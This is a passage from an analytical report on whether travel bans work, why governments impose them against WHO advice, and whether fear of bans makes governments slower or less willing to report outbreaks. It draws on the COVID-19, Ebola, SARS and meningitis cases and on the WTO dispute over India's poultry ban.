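This success is consistent with the arithmetic. Each further halving of infected arrivals delays an outbreak by another doubling time, so a country that stops 99% of them gains twice as much delay as one that stops 90%. Quarantine makes such high percentages possible because it catches infected people whom a ban exempts. Strong domestic measures then limit spread from the few who are missed. *Eliminating COVID-19* (2020) found that travel cuts merely delay an outbreak if a country does little else, but can determine whether it eliminates the disease if it also enforces strict social distancing.

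Colizza, who also worked on the 2014 Ebola model, accepts in *Travel control measures during emerging epidemic outbreaks* (2026) that the strictest border controls of the COVID-19 pandemic greatly reduced both imported cases and local spread, but doubts that most countries could afford or sustain them. Karen Grépin, a health policy scholar at the University of Hong Kong, is more positive. She says in *Travel Restrictions & Other Cross-Border Pandemic Control Measures Need More Coordination* (Santos, 2021) that travel measures undoubtedly worked in various contexts during the pandemic, although they need a strong public health response alongside them.

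A shorter delay can be valuable too. In ten days a health ministry can distribute test kits, train staff to isolate patients and give many booster vaccinations. Poletto and colleagues noted that companies were hurrying Ebola vaccines into trials in 2014, so a few weeks might have mattered more than usual. The value of a delay depends on how the government uses it, and a ban that replaces preparation is probably worth very little.

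The precautionary case for acting early is that a ban does most good before the disease arrives, when scientists often know least about it. A government that waits for good evidence may get it only after the virus has arrived. At the meeting where Grépin spoke, the legal scholar Barbara von Tigerstrom said that if travel restrictions are to be useful, "the more quickly the better". Roojin Habibi, one of the lawyers behind the Stellenbosch Consensus, questioned there whether governments need a precautionary principle when they already have scientific evidence to guide them. As with the legal test in Article 43, von Tigerstrom's argument is stronger for a new virus and Habibi's for a well-studied disease such as Ebola.

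This evidence gives little support to the usual ban after an outbreak report, which names a few countries and exempts the government's own citizens. The governments that kept COVID-19 out applied strict rules to nearly all arrivals and kept them in place for a long time. The narrower ban harms the reporting country almost as much as those rules would, but lets far more infected people through.

### Why governments impose bans they agreed to avoid

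On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, a senior official in Oman's health ministry, told a government committee that WHO had advised against travel restrictions over COVID-19. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. The government therefore imposed the ban knowing that WHO advised against it. Al-Abri told Eaton and Humphreys that such decisions are ultimately up to national governments (*The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, 2020).

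The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues that governments face a commitment problem. All of them benefit in the long run if countries can report outbreaks without fear of bans. But during an outbreak, a government benefits at home immediately from a ban, while the damage to future reporting comes later and affects every country. A government may therefore have sincerely agreed to restraint in 2005 and still prefer a ban when an outbreak occurs.

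Travel bans give governments "political cover" at home (Worsnop, 2016, *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*). A ban is visible and seems likely to work. If the disease arrives anyway, ministers can say they did what they could, whereas a government that kept its borders open will face accusations of negligence. In October 2014, when WHO was advising against Ebola bans, about 70% of Americans wanted tighter entry restrictions.

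Worsnop tested this idea on the 2009 influenza pandemic, when 47 of WHO's 193 members imposed trade or travel barriers against its advice. If governments use barriers as cover, those that expect to cope badly with an outbreak should have the most reason to impose them, particularly if they depend on voters. Worsnop classed a health system as strong if it could diagnose influenza A in people before the pandemic, which 86 countries could, and rated how democratic each country was on a standard index from −10 to 10. The analysis also accounted for wealth, trade, air connections, past experience of SARS and dependence on the United States, which had many cases and was the main target of the barriers.

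Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose barriers. El Salvador, with a democracy score of 7 and a weak system, had an estimated 38% probability of imposing one, compared with 10% for Colombia, which was similarly democratic but had a stronger system. At that level of democracy, countries with weak systems were also about five times as likely as those with stronger systems to impose a barrier on any given day. In less democratic countries, the strength of the health system made no significant difference.

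The pattern appears only in democracies, which Worsnop treats as evidence against a medical explanation, because dictatorships with weak hospitals should also have good medical reasons to keep a disease out. The barriers themselves also support the political explanation, because 42 of the 47 states banned imports of pigs, pork or other meat, which WHO said did nothing to stop the virus. Jordan banned fresh American pork, although the little American pork it imported was frozen or heat-treated. A Jordanian official called the ban a precaution prompted by public pressure and fear. However, the prevalence of meat bans limits how far the study applies to restrictions on people. Entry bans can at least delay a disease, so governments may impose them for both political and medical reasons.

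Voters' support for bans is broad but not very firm. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, asked about 6,100 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to read an invented news story about a future influenza pandemic. In the story, the government was considering a ban on travel to and from the country where the outbreak began. Respondents learned that their country already had 52 confirmed cases, which should have made a ban look less useful, but large majorities in both countries still supported it.

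Kobayashi and Heinrich varied whether the opposition party supported or criticised the ban, and whether the story mentioned that WHO advised against it. Criticism from the opposition moderately reduced support for the ban, and criticism that cited WHO reduced it further. But the opposition gained no credit for being right, and in the British sample, criticising the ban without citing WHO slightly increased people's confidence in the government relative to the opposition. An opposition party therefore has little reason to tell voters about WHO's advice, and Kobayashi and Heinrich note that the news media in many countries also rarely mentioned it during COVID-19. The story was hypothetical, and opinions might be harder to change when people are actually afraid.

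Most of the cost of a ban falls on people who cannot vote in the country that imposes it. In December 2021, for example, hotel owners in South Africa lost British guests. Bates and colleagues point out that a ban can also hurt the country that imposes it through lost trade and tourism. Governments do respond to such losses. Colombia considered banning pork imports in 2009 but decided against it after its own pork industry objected. A small, poor country that reports an outbreak seldom has such allies abroad, because few foreign businesses depend on it. It also has little power to retaliate. Worsnop found no evidence that even the United States punished the countries that banned its pork, although it warned them to lift the bans.

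Some governments may also impose restrictions for reasons unrelated to disease. Worsnop and colleagues suggest that governments can use an outbreak as an excuse for immigration or trade measures that would otherwise look discriminatory. Such motives are hard to prove in a particular case, because a government that had them would give the same public health reasons as any other.

It is less clear how much governments copy one another. Once all the neighbouring countries have closed their borders, a minister has an obvious reason to do the same, since any imported case would then look like the minister's fault. Worsnop found no significant sign of regional copying in 2009 and some evidence of it during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. In 2020 the European countries that share open borders acted together, but by agreement rather than by copying. Governments that impose bans in the same week may also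 be reacting separately to the same news.

### The emergency declaration as a trigger

WHO's declaration of a PHEIC is one such piece of news. It comes with travel advice, usually against bans, but it also signals to governments and voters that an outbreak is dangerous. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) examined whether the alarm influenced governments more than the advice did during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Guinea had reported the outbreak in March, but WHO did not declare the PHEIC until 8 August, which made it easier to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the epidemic itself.

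Worsnop used newspapers and government documents to date each country's first restriction. Of 194 states, 44 imposed one, and only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration. Almost half of the 44 acted in the two weeks after it. After adjusting for the number of cases, about 1.3 more countries a day imposed restrictions in those two weeks than at other times. This difference remained after adjusting for media coverage. The number of cases and deaths had no clear effect on how many did so. A second, smaller wave followed in mid-October, after a nurse in Dallas caught the disease.

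African countries were more likely than others to impose bans in those two weeks, but rich countries were not. This counts against the objection that rich countries had become frightened in early August and both pressed WHO to act and imposed bans themselves. The dates are not perfect, since Poletto and colleagues list a Ghanaian ban on flights from 1 August, a week before the declaration, but one or two such corrections would not change the overall pattern.

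In *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) recorded when each state first imposed a COVID-19 restriction that went against WHO's advice. Only 27 states, or 14%, did so before WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020. The number of states imposing their first such restriction jumped in the three days after the declaration, and again after WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. Several governments, including those of Japan, Jamaica and the United States, cited one of these announcements as a reason for their restrictions.

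This evidence is weaker than that from 2014. The analysis accounted for new cases, media coverage and other important events, but too much happened in those weeks for any statistical method to fully separate the causes. By mid-March Europe had become the centre of the pandemic, and many governments would surely have closed their borders whatever WHO called it. Every state had imposed some restriction by the end of March, so the declaration probably affected when governments acted more than whether they did.

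The American ban of May 2026 fits the same pattern, since it came the day after the PHEIC declaration, but the Omicron bans do not. The United Kingdom imposed its ban a day before WHO classified the variant. An alarming report from the affected country can evidently be enough to trigger a ban, so WHO could not reliably protect such a country by delaying its own declaration.

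## Does the prospect of restrictions make governments report less?

The prospect of restrictions probably makes some governments report less in some outbreaks, but the size of the effect is unknown. A study of meningitis in Africa gives the idea some support, and in a few cases officials seem to have delayed a report to protect trade or tourism. However, many late reports have other causes, and several countries have continued to report outbreaks after earlier reports led to heavy losses.

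### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government has found an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- *A* is the value of the aid that a report brings, such as vaccines and outside experts.
- *C* is the cost of the restrictions that other countries impose once they know.
- *G* is the extra harm at home if the government conceals the outbreak, which then grows for longer.
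- *q* is the probability that others discover a concealed outbreak.
- *P* is the further penalty for having concealed it, such as lost trust.

A government that reports gets *A* − *C*. A government that conceals the outbreak suffers *G* for certain and, with probability *q*, both *C* and *P*, so it can expect −*G* − *q*(*C* + *P*). Reporting is at least as good as concealment when

A + G + qP ≥ (1 − q)C

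The left side is everything the government gives up or risks by not reporting, and the right side is the cost of the restrictions it can expect to avoid. With *A* = 10, *G* = 20, *P* = 30 and *C* = 100, the better choice depends on the chance of discovery.

| Probability of discovery (q) | A + G + qP | (1 − q)C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 70 | Conceal |
| 0.5 | 45 | 50 | Conceal |
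| 0.7 | 51 | 30 | Report |
| 0.9 | 57 | 10 | Report |

The government switches to reporting once *q* reaches about 0.54. Milder restrictions can also make it switch. At *q* = 0.5, it does better by reporting if *C* falls below 90.

The total loss from restrictions therefore matters less than the part a government can avoid by staying silent. South Africa lost a great deal after it reported Omicron, but *q* was close to 1, so silence would have saved little. A remote country with few foreign visitors could avoid a larger share of its losses. The disease also matters. If the outbreak would kill many more people at home, so that *G* is 60 instead of 20, reporting is the better choice once *q* reaches 0.23. Governments have the most reason to conceal an outbreak that does modest harm at home but alarms other countries.

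Medical aid is often worth several orders of magnitude less than restrictions cost, according to *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. If so, *A* hardly affects whether a government reports. Frightened tourists and customers also cause some of the losses after a report. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, mention that Kenya lost visitors who feared Ebola, although the outbreak was far away. A government might therefore stay silent even if it trusted other governments to keep their borders open.

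Reporting also depends on local officials. News of an outbreak usually passes through them, and they may hide it because they fear for their careers. National aid does little for them, and they may judge the chance of discovery quite differently from a minister in the capital.

### Why a government may prefer not to look

A government can avoid the choice by not finding the outbreak. If other countries don't penalise a government for an outbreak it honestly missed, its expected loss from ignorance in the model is *G* + *qC*, without *P*. At *q* = 0.6, the government can expect −90 if it reports, −98 if it conceals and −80 if it never finds out. It would report an outbreak it knew about, but it does better not to know. With these numbers, that is true whenever *q* is between about 0.54 and 0.70. A heavier penalty for concealment would not make ignorance less attractive.

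The economists Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In it, a country first decides how much to spend on surveillance and then whether to report what it finds. If it reports, WHO provides medical assistance and trading partners impose sanctions, by which Malani and Laxminarayan mean refusing to trade. The country reports if

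S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

Here *S* is the cost of the sanctions and *y* is the loss from a full epidemic at home. The probability that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is *p*(0) without assistance and *p*(*c*) with it, so the right side is the expected loss that assistance prevents.

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country 200, and assistance lowers its probability from 50% to 20%. Assistance then prevents an expected loss of 60, and the country reports an outbreak if sanctions cost no more than that. But the country's incentive to spend money on surveillance depends on how much of the 60 is left after sanctions. Finding the outbreak is worth 20 if sanctions cost 40, but only 5 if they cost 55, although the country would report it in both cases. Harsher sanctions can therefore weaken surveillance well before they stop a government from reporting the outbreaks it finds.

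The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), adds that some sanctions encourage reporting. A country has less to lose by reporting an outbreak if others already restrict trade with it because they suspect it has missed one. The American Omicron ban treated Lesotho and Malawi roughly this way. Such measures also harm countries that have no outbreak.

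Another result is that better tests may not lead to more reports, because trading partners respond more harshly to a more reliable positive result. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009) describes a related model in which countries invest less in surveillance for diseases that spread either very fast or very slowly, because early detection makes less difference for those diseases.

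These models show which way the incentives push, but they can't show how strongly real governments respond.

### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides the most direct evidence on this question. It covers the cases of meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous infection of the membranes around the brain, that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two events in that period changed what a country could expect if it reported the disease.

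In 1987 an outbreak occurred during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The next year Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, which cost about $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens.

The second event followed a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996. WHO formed an international group to provide subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed a threshold, so a country now had to report its cases to get the vaccine.

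For each year, Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether a country had reported any cases and whether this had changed since the year before. They then compared the average yearly change in 1980–1987, 1989–1995 and 1997–2002, leaving out 1988 and 1996 because the rules changed partway through those years. The regression allowed for fixed differences between countries. They used measles reports as a comparison because a general decline in health services would affect both diseases, but the two events should have affected only meningitis.

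The table shows the change in the share of countries reporting any cases, in percentage points a year, compared with the roughly flat trend before 1988.

| Disease | After the Saudi rules (1989–1995) | After the vaccine supply began (1997–2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 (not statistically significant) | −0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 (borderline) | +6.6 |

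A fall of five percentage points a year for seven years amounts to about 19 fewer of the 54 countries reporting meningitis. But measles reporting also fell slightly, and after accounting for that, chance is a more plausible explanation for the fall in meningitis reporting. The rise after 1996 remains clear. The study is therefore better evidence that rewards increase reporting than that penalties reduce it.

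Most of the countries that stopped reporting were outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Between 1966 and 1979, the average country outside the belt had reported about 300 cases a year, compared with almost 1,400 for the average country inside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with few past cases can more credibly claim to have none. This fits the simple model, because such a country has a lower *q*.

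The study's main weakness is that it counts reports, and the true number of outbreaks is unknown. Vaccinating pilgrims might have reduced the disease itself. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that reporting should then have fallen just as much inside the belt, and that the vaccine supply after 1996 should have reduced reports instead of increasing them.

A harder objection is that some of the fall in reporting after 1987 may reflect the end of an epidemic. Meningitis epidemics in the region come every 5 to 12 years, and the number of reporting countries peaked in 1987. Countries outside the belt might have cases only in the worst years, which would explain why they were the most likely to stop reporting. Measles is a poor check on this because it has its own cycle. Laxminarayan and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with two-year changes, but this only partly answers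 the objection. The objection weakens the finding about vaccines much less, since the end of the 1996 epidemic should have led to fewer reports, not more.

WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis when the vaccine supply began. The method should have improved reporting most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it, so the method probably explains only part of the increase. After 1988, reporting fell more steeply in countries with Muslim populations, which is consistent with governments protecting their pilgrims. This is weak evidence, though, because the non-Muslim group had only six countries.

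It is also unclear how far the results apply to entry bans. The Saudi measure was a loosely enforced vaccination rule, and many pilgrims got in without the vaccine. A ban on all travellers would be a much heavier penalty, but a disease alarming enough for other countries to impose one might also be harder to hide.

### What changed when WHO could publish without consent

Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, tests the theory another way, by looking at what happened when outbreaks became harder to hide. Since the 2005 revision of the IHR, WHO has been able to post an outbreak on its public news page without the government's confirmation. If fear of restrictions had kept some governments quiet, those that expected the harshest restrictions should have started reporting more after the revision.

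Ge argues that these are countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, and that such countries can expect less aid and stricter bans. Ge measures this distance by how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States, and counts the outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Notices about the more distant countries rose relative to the others after the revision. There was no such rise for countries distant from China or Russia.

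This is consistent with the idea that some governments had been withholding reports. But the outcome is a count of what WHO published, so the rise could partly reflect WHO's new freedom rather than a change in what governments told it. The result held when Ge removed notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. The size of the estimate is very uncertain, because it grew about fourfold when Ge allowed each country its own trend over time.

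WHO may have used the new power less than the theory assumes. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO still generally needs laboratory confirmation and the national authorities' consent to verify an outbreak.

*Concealing Disease* examines how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, rather than the number of reports. It finds evidence that both unwillingness and inability to report contributed to delays. This supports the view that the prospect of political and economic harm influences reporting, though countries can be unwilling to report for reasons other than fear of restrictions.

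### Peru, India and China

Writers on this subject usually cite cholera in Peru, plague in India and SARS in China. Of the three governments, only China's clearly kept quiet about its outbreak, and another explanation for its silence has better support than fear of restrictions.

Peru reported cholera in 1991, and its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan put the loss of food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost the country in medical care and lost work. The National Research Council cites Peru as a country that reported promptly to maintain a good reputation, even though doing so was expensive. Peru's losses may have discouraged other governments from reporting outbreaks.

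The 1994 plague outbreak in India is similar. It became public knowledge within days as residents fled the city of Surat, and several countries then cut flights to India or blocked its goods. Ge notes that it and other outbreaks of the early 1990s helped persuade governments to begin revising the IHR. The case is good evidence that outbreaks can bring costly restrictions, but not that governments conceal outbreaks to avoid them.

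Officials in India have also recorded cholera outbreaks as gastroenteritis and other vague illnesses, according to the National Research Council. This is closer to concealment, but the motive is uncertain, because a vague label can help a government protect exports, prevent panic, or hide the failings of its water supply.

China kept quiet about SARS at first. In November 2002, a global media-monitoring system alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. WHO asked for information, but the government dismissed the request. On 11 February 2003, after news reports in Hong Kong and a second request from WHO, the health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that the ministry later acknowledged the outbreak had begun on 16 November. China did not let WHO's teams visit Guangdong, the province where the disease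 emerged, until early April.

The best-documented reasons for the delay are domestic. Lencucha and Bandara cite research by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, who found that a "top secret" report was reportedly held up for three days because nobody present had authority to open it. The city government in Guangzhou declared the disease under control too early. When people criticised its response, the provincial government stopped reporting on the disease. Officials may also have worried about trade and tourism, but secrecy rules and the wish to avoid blame could explain most of the delay on their own. The version of the IHR then in force also did not require China to report a new disease.

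If the aim was to protect the economy, it failed. Hotels in China lost about 80% of their guests during the epidemic.

Those losses may have encouraged silence about the next disease. The National Research Council reports that after SARS, economic interests in East Asia pressed the heads of national veterinary services to delay declaring outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu. Indonesian officials had unofficially detected the virus by August 2003, but the government did not declare it until 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia declared outbreaks between 8 and 23 January. The virus is very unlikely to have reached five countries within three weeks, so some of them had probably known about it for longer. Perhaps each government had less to lose once its neighbours had declared outbreaks.

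Bird flu is a better example than the three usual ones because there is evidence that people who stood to lose money applied pressure. But the National Research Council also blames poor laboratories and a lack of skilled staff, and it doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the delay. The declarations also concerned a poultry disease, which threatened exports unusually directly.

### The 2019 dispute over declaring an emergency

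Fear of bans can also affect the people who advise WHO on whether to declare a PHEIC. An Ebola epidemic began in the DRC in August 2018. By 14 June 2019, when the Emergency Committee met about it for the third time, there had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and the virus had just reached Uganda. The committee still advised against declaring a PHEIC.

The official reason was that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. In the transcript of WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but said the committee believed that formal recommendations from WHO would not improve the response. He added that members had differing views and had debated at length the "possible unintended consequences" of a declaration.

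Aavitsland gave suspended flights and closed borders as examples of those consequences (Medical Xpress, 2019). He said there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration but potentially a lot to lose, because restrictions could severely harm the Congolese economy (Arab News, *WHO panel decides not to declare international Ebola emergency*).

Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical research charity Wellcome, disagreed. In *WHO under pressure over Ebola response*, he argued that a declaration would have brought more political support and released more money. WHO had received only $43.6 million of the $98 million it needed for February to July. When a journalist raised this, Aavitsland replied that declaring a PHEIC to raise funds would be a misuse.

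By the same reasoning, withholding a declaration to prevent bans would seem wrong, since neither preventing bans nor raising donations is part of the definition of a PHEIC. But the committee had a better legal basis for considering bans than donations, because Article 12 of the IHR requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic.

WHO declared the Ebola outbreak a public health emergency of international concern on 17 July 2019. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reported that Robert Steffen, who chaired the emergency committee, warned governments not to use the declaration as an excuse for trade or travel restrictions.

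This dispute shows that the prospect of bans can count against declaring an international emergency, even after a government has reported its cases. It is not evidence that governments conceal outbreaks, because the DRC was already reporting. The fear of bans was realistic, since Worsnop found that many countries restricted travel soon after the 2014 declaration, but it did not prevent the fast declaration of 2026.

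### Weak surveillance and the chance of discovery

A government cannot report an outbreak that nobody has recognised. In the DRC in 2026, the provincial laboratory's test could not detect the virus responsible, and a promise not to restrict travel or trade would not have changed that.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* studied the experience of field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks where they occur. Many of the obstacles they faced were practical: too few staff, inadequate tests, difficult transport, and health workers who lacked the time or knowledge to report. They also described political, socioeconomic and bureaucratic barriers. The study covers reporting below the national level, so it is better evidence about why national governments learn of outbreaks late than about what ministers do with the information.

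Weak surveillance may seem more important than it is because so much research has focused on it. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the plan for the same study, notes that earlier work mostly examined whether countries were able to detect and report outbreaks. Researchers who ask about laboratories and staff will get answers about those subjects. Officials are also more likely to admit to an interviewer that tests were poor than that a minister wanted to protect the tourist season.

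The two explanations can both apply to the same outbreak. When Ebola spread in Guinea in 2014, its scale made accurate information hard to collect, but Lencucha and Bandara think the political risks of revealing its extent mattered too. And if Malani and Laxminarayan are right, weak surveillance is partly a result of the expected penalty, though poor countries have many other reasons for having few laboratories.

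Unofficial reports may have made governments less tempted to conceal outbreaks. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* finds that countries with more internet use and a freer press tend to have shorter reporting delays. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares WHO's reports with those of ProMED-mail, an independent alert service, and finds that the gap in timing is associated with civil liberties and human development.

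The simple model predicts both findings if journalists and doctors who can speak freely increase *q*. But free countries also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, so their governments may find out about outbreaks sooner. Neither study can show whether fear of restrictions caused a particular delay.

### Reporting after Omicron

Some of the strongest contrary evidence comes from South Africa, which reported Omicron despite the earlier British ban over Beta. Richard Lessells, an infectious disease doctor on the team that identified Omicron, said the team knew that sharing its findings would probably bring new bans, but thought it more important to give other countries time to prepare (Green, 2022, *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?*).

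The simple model leaves out this kind of professional duty and treats the decision to report as the government's alone. Modern sequencing involves university laboratories, foreign collaborators and public databases, so a minister who wanted to suppress a result would need many people to cooperate. South African scientists kept publishing after the Omicron bans, and in April 2022 they reported two more lineages of the variant, BA.4 and BA.5.

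Lessells worried that scientists in other countries would be more reluctant to share information after seeing what happened to South Africa. Victoria Fan, a health policy scholar then at the University of Hawaiʻi, co-wrote an article urging African governments to use their information as leverage for better treatment. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin told Green that it "would cause chaos" if researchers stopped sharing, but admitted there was little to prevent it.

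Indonesia had already done something similar in late 2006, when it stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories. The dispute was over companies using Indonesian samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not expect to receive. The case shows that governments sometimes withhold information to protect their interests, but it is not an example of a government doing so to avoid an entry ban. In the simple model, Indonesia's complaint was that *A* was too small, not that *C* was too large.

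No published study seems to have measured whether the Omicron bans reduced sequencing or sharing. A good study would compare the countries under the bans with similar countries that escaped them, before and after November 2021. It would have to account for the number of infections and tests, because a country that tests fewer people has fewer samples to sequence. It would also need to separate the effect of the bans from the worldwide decline in testing as the pandemic eased. Even then, fewer sequences would not prove concealment, and a government could keep sequencing at the same rate while delaying the few results that mattered.

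Until someone does this work, the only evidence is South Africa's record and experts' predictions. South Africa's record is weak evidence about other countries. The country has excellent laboratories, a free press and many international visitors, so it could not have concealed a new variant for long. The bans are more likely to have influenced the government of a country with few of these, and such a country would also be less likely to find a variant.

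### Why hidden outbreaks make the effect hard to measure

The number of reports that researchers can count depends on three things they usually cannot observe separately:

reports = outbreaks × share detected × share of detected outbreaks reported

A country may report fewer outbreaks after a ban even if it has not become more secretive. Suppose it has 20 outbreaks in a decade, detects half of them and reports 80% of those it detects, which makes eight reports. Its neighbours then impose a harsh ban, and it makes only six reports in the next decade. It may have become more secretive and reported 60% of the outbreaks it detected. But the number of reports would also fall to six if it had only 15 outbreaks, or if its laboratories detected 37.5% of outbreaks instead of 50%. If the ban led the government to cut its surveillance budget, the ban would have reduced detection without anyone concealing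 an outbreak.

Researchers try to estimate the true number of outbreaks from other sources. Ge used the GIDEON database, which gathers medical publications and official documents after the event, and found that the main result held. This helps with outbreaks that a government played down at the time and doctors later described, but not with outbreaks that left no record.

Case histories probably make concealment look rarer and less successful than it is, because the known examples are mostly failures. China's delay in reporting SARS became widely known because the disease spread to about 30 countries. If another government concealed a small outbreak that then died out, it would not appear in any list of cases. Studies of reporting delays would also miss it, since they can measure a delay only if the outbreak eventually became known.

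Even when a government has clearly delayed a report, its motive is hard to establish. Tanzania faced public criticism for withholding information about suspected Ebola in 2019, but denied having done so. An official who suppresses a report to protect exports is unlikely to write down the reason, and can usually give another explanation, such as a test that needed repeating.

Researchers can partly overcome these problems by studying infected travellers. If visitors returning from a country keep falling ill with a disease that its government says is absent or rare, researchers can estimate how many cases it has missed or concealed. The method needs a reasonable number of travellers and good testing where they arrive. Entry bans reduce the number of travellers, so they remove some of the evidence that could reveal a hidden outbreak.

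## What could make reporting less costly?

Countries that export animals and food also risk being penalized for reporting disease. If a country reports bird flu on one farm, others may stop buying poultry from the whole country. But the exporting country can take the dispute to a WTO tribunal and may eventually win the right to retaliate, a remedy that has no equivalent in the IHR.

### The trade rules on animal disease

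The main treaty is the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), in force since 1995. It covers trade restrictions that protect people, animals or plants from disease and unsafe food. A government must base such a restriction on scientific principles and sufficient evidence, which normally requires a risk assessment. The restriction must not limit trade more than the government's chosen level of protection requires, or discriminate arbitrarily between foreign and domestic goods.

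If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on the available information. The government must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. WTO judges have held that this exception applies only when the evidence is too thin for an adequate risk assessment, so some remaining uncertainty about a well-studied disease is not enough.

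Article 6 requires regionalisation, which means limiting a restriction to a country's diseased zone instead of the whole country. The exporter must supply evidence that the rest of its territory is free of the disease and likely to remain so. The importer doesn't have to accept every claim, but it can't reject the idea of disease-free zones.

Members of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly the OIE) must notify it of certain animal diseases. Each year they adopt an updated code that recommends import conditions for each disease and product. If a restriction matches the code exactly, WTO judges presume that it complies with the SPS Agreement. A government may set stricter rules, but it must justify them scientifically. Bown and Hillman (2016), in *Bird Flu, the OIE, and National Regulation*, broadly approve of this design, partly because it places the burden of justification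 on that government. WHO has no equivalent code for travellers and issues its advice separately for each emergency.

### India's ban on poultry

In July 2011 India banned ten categories of products from "countries reporting" bird flu, including live birds, live pigs, eggs, and unprocessed poultry meat and feathers. A country's own report triggered the ban. The order covered both highly pathogenic strains, which kill many birds, and low pathogenic ones, which may cause no symptoms.

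According to the WTO Appellate Body's *India* (2015), the final ruling in the dispute that followed, the United States notified no highly pathogenic outbreaks between 2004 and January 2014 but did notify low pathogenic strains in poultry. India notified 95 highly pathogenic outbreaks between the end of 2003 and March 2013, and had never notified a low pathogenic one. India was therefore banning American poultry because of mild strains that American authorities had looked for and reported. When bird flu broke out in India, the government restricted trade only within 10 kilometres of the outbreak.

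India argued that it had no low pathogenic strains and so had more to fear from importing them. The WTO panel that first heard the case consulted three independent experts, who agreed that India's surveillance could not reliably detect these strains. The experts also pointed out that the strains are widespread in wild ducks, which are common in India. The panel ruled that India had not proved the strains were absent, though it did not decide whether they were present. It also ruled that India was discriminating arbitrarily by banning foreign poultry over a risk it was not properly checking for at home.

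That part of the ruling matters most for reporting, because without it a country could penalise others for what their surveillance finds and avoid the same treatment by not testing its own animals.

The panel decided nearly every claim in favour of the United States in October 2014. India appealed, and the Appellate Body ruled in June 2015.

| Duty | The panel's objection to India's ban | Result on appeal |
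|---|---|---|
| Base measures on international standards | The ban contradicted WOAH's code, which distinguishes between strains and between zones | Upheld |
| Assess the risk | India had no valid risk assessment | Upheld |
| Rely on sufficient scientific evidence | India had none, since it had not assessed the risk | Reversed for fresh poultry meat and eggs from countries reporting low pathogenic strains |
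| Avoid arbitrary discrimination | India treated foreign poultry more harshly than its own | Upheld |
| Restrict trade no more than necessary | Following WOAH's code would have given enough protection | Upheld, for the products the code covers |
| Recognise disease-free zones | The ban applied to whole countries | Upheld |

The Appellate Body partly reversed the panel's findings on a narrow point, because the panel had not considered whether India's scientific evidence could make up for the missing risk assessment. The Appellate Body was unable to settle that question itself.

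On regionalisation, India said its law allowed it to recognise disease-free zones and that the United States had never proposed any. The panel replied that a government's measures must, at a minimum, not contradict the idea of such zones. The 2011 order did not provide for them, and India had told other governments that its conditions were the same for all countries.

### Twelve years to a settlement

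The United States first asked India for consultations on 6 March 2012, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case record, *Measures Concerning the Importation of Certain Agricultural Products from the United States*. The United States took just over three years to win the case and more than eight to gain anything from it.

In July 2016 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against $450 million of Indian trade a year, according to Agarwal's *India, US, and their WTO Dispute on Importation of Certain Agricultural Products* (2016). Bown and Hillman estimate that American poultry exports to India had been worth $2 million a year or less. The claim was evidently based on the market American producers hoped for as India's middle class grew. India maintained that it now complied and asked for a new panel. The American government argued in USTR's *India* (2018) that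 there was no evidence of this. The arbitration over retaliation was still open in July 2022, when the arbitrator sent the communication in the WTO's *India* (2022).

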